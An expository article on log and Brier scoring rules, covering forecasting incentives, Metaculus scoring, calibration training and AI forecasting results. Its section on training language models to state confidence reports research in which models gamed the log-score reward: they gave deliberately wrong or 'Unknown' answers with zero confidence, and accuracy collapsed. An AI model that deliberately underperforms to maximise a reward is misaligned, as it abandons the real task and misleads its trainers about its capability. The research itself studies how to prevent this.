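Selten's remaining objection was that the log score lacks the symmetry he called neutrality, as the values of 0.144 and 0.071 in the table show. But the asymmetry reflects how quickly evidence accumulates. If one theory gives success a 90% chance on each trial and another gives it 99%, a Bayes factor of 100 in favour of the right theory takes about 32 trials on average to build up when the 90% theory is right, and about 65 when the 99% theory is right. The difference arises because one failure is strong evidence against the 99% theory, while one success is only weak evidence against the 90% theory. Neutrality therefore seems a poor requirement for a score meant to measure evidence, though it may suit someone who cares only about the distance between two forecasts.

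### How much the choice matters in practice

Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, used five years of exam results from 1,030 students in a graduate decision analysis course at Stanford. The exam had 15 questions with four possible answers each, and students gave a probability to every answer. Bickel ranked the students by log score and again by a quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score. The rank correlation between total scores was 0.991, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For single questions it ranged from 0.906 to 0.999.

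Rankings under the two scores can be highly correlated even when some students' positions change a lot. On one question, a tenth of the students would have dropped at least 21 percentile points in the ranking under the Brier score. With four possible answers, the Brier score also depends on how a student divided probability among the wrong answers. The instructors had told students to expect log scoring, so the students might have answered differently under another rule.

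Bickel also examined risk aversion, which leads people to hedge towards equal probabilities instead of maximising their expected score. Bickel modelled this with exponential utility, u(x) = -e^(-x/R), where x is the score and R is the person's risk tolerance. To compare the rules fairly, Bickel scaled each one to give 1 point for certainty in the right answer and 0 points for equal probabilities.

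For a yes/no question with R = 10, Bickel's equations imply the following answers:

| Believed probability | Stated under log scoring | Stated under quadratic scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 72.3% | 71.6% |
| 90% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
| 99% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

The largest distortion was smaller under log scoring than under the other two rules across a wide range of cases, which is surprising for a rule with unlimited penalties. The pattern doesn't hold for probabilities near 0 or 1, where log scoring distorts answers more. The differences are small. Bickel cites a 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson in which the choice of rule made little difference to people's answers. Raising the number of points at stake had more effect, and led people to give the most likely answer a lower probability.

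The choice between the two scores matters more when a set of questions mixes coin flips with rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin-flip questions, and so gets a Brier score of 0.25 on them. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but scores 0.15 on the coin-flip questions. The second forecaster has the better average Brier score, about 0.10 against 0.125. Paleka and colleagues conclude that average Brier scores give too little weight to skill on rare events.

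The log score reduces this problem but still ranks the coin-flip specialist first. If she is calibrated and equally confident on each coin-flip question, she gives about 82% to the answers she favours. Her average log loss is then 0.338, compared with 0.347 for the rare-event specialist. The rare-event specialist's improvement over someone who knows only the base rates is 92% as large as hers under the log score, but only 47.5% as large under the Brier score. For events much rarer than 5%, even the log score gives little credit on average for perfect knowledge, because there was little uncertainty to remove. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, along with calibration.

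### What a floor does to incentives

Setting a minimum probability for forecasts keeps log scores finite. If the minimum is 1%, the largest possible log loss is 4.61. Metaculus, for example, limits how extreme a forecast can be.

The drawback of a floor is that forecasters no longer have a reason to distinguish probabilities below it. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) note in *Rewarding Doubt* that every forecast beyond the limit earns the same reward. With a 1% floor, someone who knows that an event has a 0.1% chance gets the same score as someone who thinks it has a 0.9% chance. The first forecaster also scores an average of 0.007 nats per question less than she would by reporting 0.1% without the floor. That loss is small on most questions, but a 1% floor would make the score useless for comparing experts on one-in-a-thousand risks.

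A floor also has to limit both sides of a yes/no forecast. Suppose a system counts a forecast of 0% as 1% if the event happens, but as 100% for "no" if it doesn't. A forecast of 0% then gets a perfect score if the event doesn't happen, and the same score as a forecast of 1% if it does. Anyone who thinks the chance is below about 2.7% gets the best expected score by saying 0%, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Counting the forecast as 1% for "yes" and 99% for "no", whether or not the event happens, removes this incentive.

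### Training language models to state their confidence

Developers can use scoring rules to train a language model to give the probability that its answer is correct. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many responses, and an algorithm makes those with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing and does not reward the model for stating its confidence accurately.

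Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the log score, with a floor of 0.1%, as the reward for training a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The model answered trivia questions and then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training changed only how it stated its confidence, because the researchers treated each answer as fixed. They measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. This gap fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical questions not used in training, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but on a test of common sense it stayed at about 0.29.

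In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model's answers and stated confidence together. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the calibration gap was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% with the Brier term and 63.0% without it.

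They chose the Brier score because adding the log score to a correctness reward can make it pay to answer wrongly on purpose. Consider a model whose best answer has a 10% chance of being right. If it gives that answer and honestly reports 10% confidence, its expected reward is

0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 = -0.225.

A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence gets no reward for correctness but a perfect log score, for a total of 0. With the Brier score, a deliberate mistake also earns 0, but an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success earns an average of 0.1 - (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.01. In general, an honest attempt with chance c of success earns an average of c² with the Brier score, so the expected reward always rises with the chance of being correct.

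In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) predict that the log score will reward a deliberate mistake more than the best answer whenever that answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. They predict the same problem below 50% when the weight of the Brier score is doubled. They tested these predictions by training small models with different rewards on mathematics and reading questions. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5, a model with 3 billion parameters, on the hard questions in each set. In the modified version of HotpotQA, they removed two of the source paragraphs at random, so the model often lacked information it needed.

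| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 42% | 66% | 21% |
| Log score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness + log score | 27% | 0% | 65% | 2% |
| Correctness - 2 × Brier score | 32% | 0% | 65% | 10% |
| Correctness - Brier score | 31% | 40% | 65% | 20% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | 31% | 43% | 65% | 21% |

Rewarding the model only for the score of its stated confidence destroyed its accuracy, under both the log score and the Brier score. Adding the full log score to a reward for correctness also destroyed accuracy on DeepMath. On the modified HotpotQA, it cut accuracy from 63% to 20% on easy questions and from 21% to 2% on hard ones, so the model gave up more often where it was less likely to succeed. Some of its responses were just "Unknown", with zero confidence. That answer can be useful to a user, but a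 model that stops trying hard questions has little chance to get better at them.

The incentive does not always have this effect. Tan and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy on the ordinary HotpotQA questions. When Damani and colleagues asked a larger Qwen model to predict random draws from five options, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, but when they trained it on modified HotpotQA questions, it kept answering and reached 59.5% accuracy on the ordinary ones. They suspect the outcome depends on both the questions and the size of the model.

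The last row of the table shows that the log score can work with a floor and a smaller weight. The lowest confidence the model could report was scored as about 0.5%, which limited the penalty for a correct answer given with almost no confidence. The reward for correctness was about 5.3 times the weight of the log score, so a better answer was always worth giving.

Tan and colleagues also tested a reward that is steep only near 100% confidence. A model that states confidence c gets c if it is right and c + ln(1 - c) if it is wrong. This keeps the log score's unlimited penalty for confident mistakes without rewarding deliberate mistakes. On BigMath, it produced well-calibrated confidence and about the same accuracy as training on correctness alone. On hard DeepMath questions, accuracy was 29%, compared with 42% for training on correctness alone.

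## Its use on Metaculus, in calibration training and on AI questions

Metaculus wants good forecasts of unlikely events with large consequences, so it chose the log score over the Brier score. The log score responds more to differences among probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

### The Baseline and Peer scores

The log score of a yes/no forecast is never positive, which users found unintuitive, so Metaculus shows them two rescaled versions. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with someone who gives every outcome the same probability. If p is the probability given to what happened, the score on a yes/no question is

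Baseline = 100(1 + log₂ p).

A 50% forecast earns 0, and an 80% forecast earns +68 if it is right and -132 if it is wrong.

Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes/no questions, so the best possible Baseline score is +99.9 and the worst is -897. A wrong forecast at either limit therefore loses about as many points as nine correct forecasts at the limit earn.

The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question:

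Peer = 100 × (own log score - average log score of the others).

If three people give an event probabilities of 90%, 70% and 40% and it happens, their Peer scores are +53.1, +15.4 and -68.5. Peer scores add up to zero on every question, because each gap between two forecasters adds to one's score and takes the same amount from the other's. Subtracting the others' average does not weaken the incentive to be honest, because a forecaster cannot change that average. A hundred Peer points equal one nat, whereas a hundred Baseline points equal one bit.

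The Peer score replaced a score that compared each forecaster with the median forecast. The median is hard to beat, so most people had negative scores, and many found this demoralising. The Peer score also adjusts for hard questions, on which everyone does badly. But honest forecasters can expect a negative Peer score on questions that others know more about, which gives them a reason to skip those questions. By contrast, their expected Baseline score is never negative.

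Metaculus's Baseline leaderboard adds up scores, which rewards answering many questions, and its Peer leaderboard averages them. When Metaculus first tried ranking by average Peer score, the leaders were people who had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the leaders were people who had answered between 30 and 40. The site now fills in zeros for anyone with fewer than 40 questions, so a short run of luck is no longer enough to lead the rankings.

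Metaculus also considered scoring numerical questions with rules that give credit for near misses, which is their main advantage over the log score. Its users were split, and Metaculus kept the log score.

### Forecasts that change over time

People can update a Metaculus forecast until the question closes, and the site averages their score over the time the question is open. In an example from Metaculus, a question stays open for five days and the answer is yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on day 1, says 40% on day 2, says 70% on day 3, keeps that forecast on day 4 and says 80% on day 5. The daily Baseline scores are 0, -32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27.

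If the event happens early, the question resolves at once, and each remaining day counts as a score of zero. Someone who said 99% from the start on a ten-month question that resolved "yes" after one month gets only about +10. Without the zeros, forecasters could expect a better score by misstating their probabilities, though the result can seem unfair to someone who was right.

Suppose a question is open for two months, and the event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first month and a 20% chance of happening at the end of the second. The honest forecast in the first month is 40%. If the site averaged only over the time before resolution, the first month's forecast would make up the whole score when the event came early, and half of it otherwise. "Yes" and "no" would then carry equal weight in the expected score (0.2 + 0.1 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no"), so the best forecast would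 be 50%. If the site scores the second month as zero after an early "yes", the first month always counts for half, and the best forecast is 40%.

Time-averaging encourages people to keep their forecasts current, which suits a site that publishes live probabilities. But it lowers the scores of people with good judgment who don't have time to follow the news. A "spot" score avoids this by counting only the forecast in place at one chosen moment.

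### Prizes and honesty

Metaculus pays tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each player's total Peer score, and pays nothing for a negative total. Squaring encourages players to answer every question and to start early. It also gives them a slight incentive to take risks, because a gain in total score raises the square by more than an equal loss lowers it.

The distortion is small for a player who expects a high total. Suppose a player thinks an event has an 80% chance and everyone else says 70%. The forecast that maximises her expected squared total is about 84.5% if she expects 300 points from the other questions, and 80.4% if she expects 2,500. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions, which seems fair for strong players but less so for those with totals near zero.

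The system that Metaculus replaced in March 2024 had a worse problem. It paid players in proportion to the exponential of their summed log scores, measured against the median forecast. Exponentiating undoes the logarithm, so for a player with a small share of the prize pool, the payout rose at least in proportion to the probability they gave to the actual outcome, which rewarded forecasts of 0% or 100%.

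A single prize for first place distorts forecasts much more. Suppose one question is left, the leader is 0.5 nats ahead of the runner-up, and both believe the event has a 60% chance. If both say 60%, the runner-up will lose. If the runner-up says 99% instead, she has a 60% chance of winning, although her expected log score falls from -0.67 to -1.85.

MacKay's remedy of collecting all forecasts in advance stops people from reacting to the standings, but it does not make honesty the best way to win. Suppose 100 people answer ten questions that are really coin flips, and all honestly say 50%. Another player picks a side each time and gives it 60%. He has a 38% chance of getting at least six right, which would put him alone in first place. If he had said 50% each time, he would have tied with everyone else.

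Even if everyone is honest, the winner may also have been lucky. For Brier scores on coin-flip questions, MacKay calculates that over 100 questions, someone whose forecasts are always off by 10 percentage points has about a 16% chance of beating a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is about 2%. His department later switched its football contest to log scores. Near the end, some players still gave one result a probability of 100%, were wrong, and finished with a score of minus infinity.

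### Calibration training

Forecasters and members of the rationalist community, an online group interested in better reasoning, practise calibration on questions whose answers are already known. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) describes the design of one training app, "Calibrate Your Judgment". A trainee answers a question, for example about trivia, politics or simple mathematics, and says how likely the answer is to be right. The app gives a score immediately and, over time, plots how often the trainee was right at each level of confidence.

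Greenberg liked the log score's mathematical properties but thought the plain version would put trainees off. In user tests, people expected to gain points for a right answer and lose them for a wrong one, but the highest possible plain log score is 0. A beginner who is certain and wrong loses infinitely many points and can never recover. Greenberg also speculated that a few huge losses could make people too cautious.

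He kept the logarithm but changed the scale. In the app, a 50% answer to a true/false question earns 0, confidence stops at 99%, and the most anyone can earn is 10 points. If p is the probability given to the right answer, the score is

10 × ln(2p) / ln(1.98).

| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +2.7 | -3.3 |
| 70% | +4.9 | -7.5 |
| 80% | +6.9 | -13.4 |
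| 90% | +8.6 | -23.6 |
| 99% | +10.0 | -57.3 |

The last two rows show how heavily log scoring penalizes misplaced near-certainty. Moving from 90% to 99% gains 1.4 points if the answer is right and loses another 33.7 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected score only for someone who is more than 96% sure. A trainee who says 99% but is right 80% of the time loses 3.5 points per question on average. Admitting complete ignorance would have scored zero, and saying 80% would have earned 2.8.

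For multiple-choice questions, the app gives zero points to an answer with the confidence of a random guess, such as 25% with four options, and does not let trainees enter a lower confidence. This also removes the incentive to make deliberate mistakes, which Damani and colleagues wanted to avoid in training language models, because the expected score of an honest answer rises with its chance of being right.

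Greenberg used improper scoring rules for questions that ask for a range, such as the number of trees in the United States. He wanted trainees to gain points whenever the truth fell inside their range, and to gain most when it fell in the middle. The standard proper rules for ranges didn't do this. He based his arguments on user tests and on ideas about how people learn, so it is still unknown whether trainees become calibrated faster with his scores than with plain log scores.

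The 99% cap limits what the app can teach. Greenberg chose the cap partly because learning to recognise one-in-a-thousand events would take an unrealistic number of practice questions.

### Scoring forecasts by and about AI

One question in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters asked whether OpenAI would file initial papers for a stock market listing before 15 March. Suppose one forecaster gave this a 2% chance and another 10%. If OpenAI did not file, their Baseline scores would be +97 and +85. If it did, the scores would be -464 and -232. The 2% forecast has the better expected score if the true chance is below about 5%.

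The tournament belongs to the FutureEval series, in which developers enter automated forecasters, or bots. Metaculus' spring analysis covers 173 bots that competed for $50,000 on 297 questions. The organisers ranked them by the sum of their spot Peer scores. Ranking by the average would have favoured bots that were lucky on a few questions. One bot with a top-five average answered only 51 questions and finished 41st.

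Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. The analysts combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best bots, using the median for yes/no questions. They chose those bots by their results on the questions that the Pros did not answer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's head-to-head score for each season. A score of zero means equal performance, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

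| Season | Bot team's score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | -11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | -8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | -17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | -20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 |

If these points are worth the same as Peer points, the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did in the second quarter of 2025, and about 0.3% more in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to show that the Pros were better forecasters. However, four individual Pros beat every individual bot.

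In spring, the Pros had the better log score on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly equal. Adding more bots to the team did not help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored -12.08.

Bots have also done well in Metaculus' contests with human players. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup with 661 points, to 621 for the best human, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places.

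Most other AI forecasting benchmarks, including ForecastBench and Prophet Arena, use the Brier score. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison depended on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Still, the finding is broadly consistent with the FutureEval results.

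*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, giving them news articles published before each forecast date. Its main measure was the Brier score, but it also compared each model's log score with the market's, using a floor of 0.001 for both sets of probabilities. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.104 nats below the market, which means it typically gave the actual outcome about 10% less probability than the market did. Traders may have had information that was missing from the news archive.

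Some of the weaker models ranked differently under the two scores. With research tools but no notes from earlier dates, Nemotron 3 Super had a slightly better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, 0.695 against 0.699. But its log score trailed the market's by 0.743 nats, compared with 0.594 for gpt-oss-120b. This suggests that Nemotron more often gave very little probability to what happened.

Ye and colleagues also trained a smaller model on forecasting transcripts from a larger one. Its log loss on later questions fell from 2.74 to 1.89, so it typically gave the actual outcome more than twice as much probability as before. Its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749. Dividing the probability equally among the possible outcomes would have scored 0.771, so the model went from worse than an even split to slightly better.

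### Why rare risks need so many questions

Many of the most important questions about AI concern unlikely disasters, and the log score separates good from bad forecasts of these very slowly. Suppose each of a series of independent events has a 1% chance. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%, the lowest probability that Metaculus accepts. The better forecaster's average advantage per question is

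0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.014 nats.

A Bayes factor of 20 in her favour requires a lead of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. At 0.014 nats per question, that takes about 213 questions on average. If the second forecaster is right and the true chance is 0.1%, he gains an average of only 0.007 nats per question and needs about 445 questions.

Even 213 questions may not be enough to tell the two forecasters apart, because the result depends heavily on a few rare events. The forecaster who said 0.1% gains 0.009 nats on the one who said 1% each time an event doesn't happen, but loses 2.30 each time one does. If the true chance is 1%, there is a 12% chance that none of the 213 events happens, and the scores then favour the wrong forecaster by about 7 to 1. The scores favour the better forecaster by at least 20 to 1 only if three or more events happen, which has a 36% chance. With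 600 questions, the chance of a lead at least that large rises to 85%.

These figures assume that the events are independent, and questions about AI risk often aren't. Two hundred questions about whether different companies will lose control of a model may all depend on whether one safety method works. If the method fails, many of the events could happen together, and the forecaster who said 0.1% would lose 2.30 nats on each one. His total loss would greatly overstate the evidence against him, because most of those losses would have the same cause.
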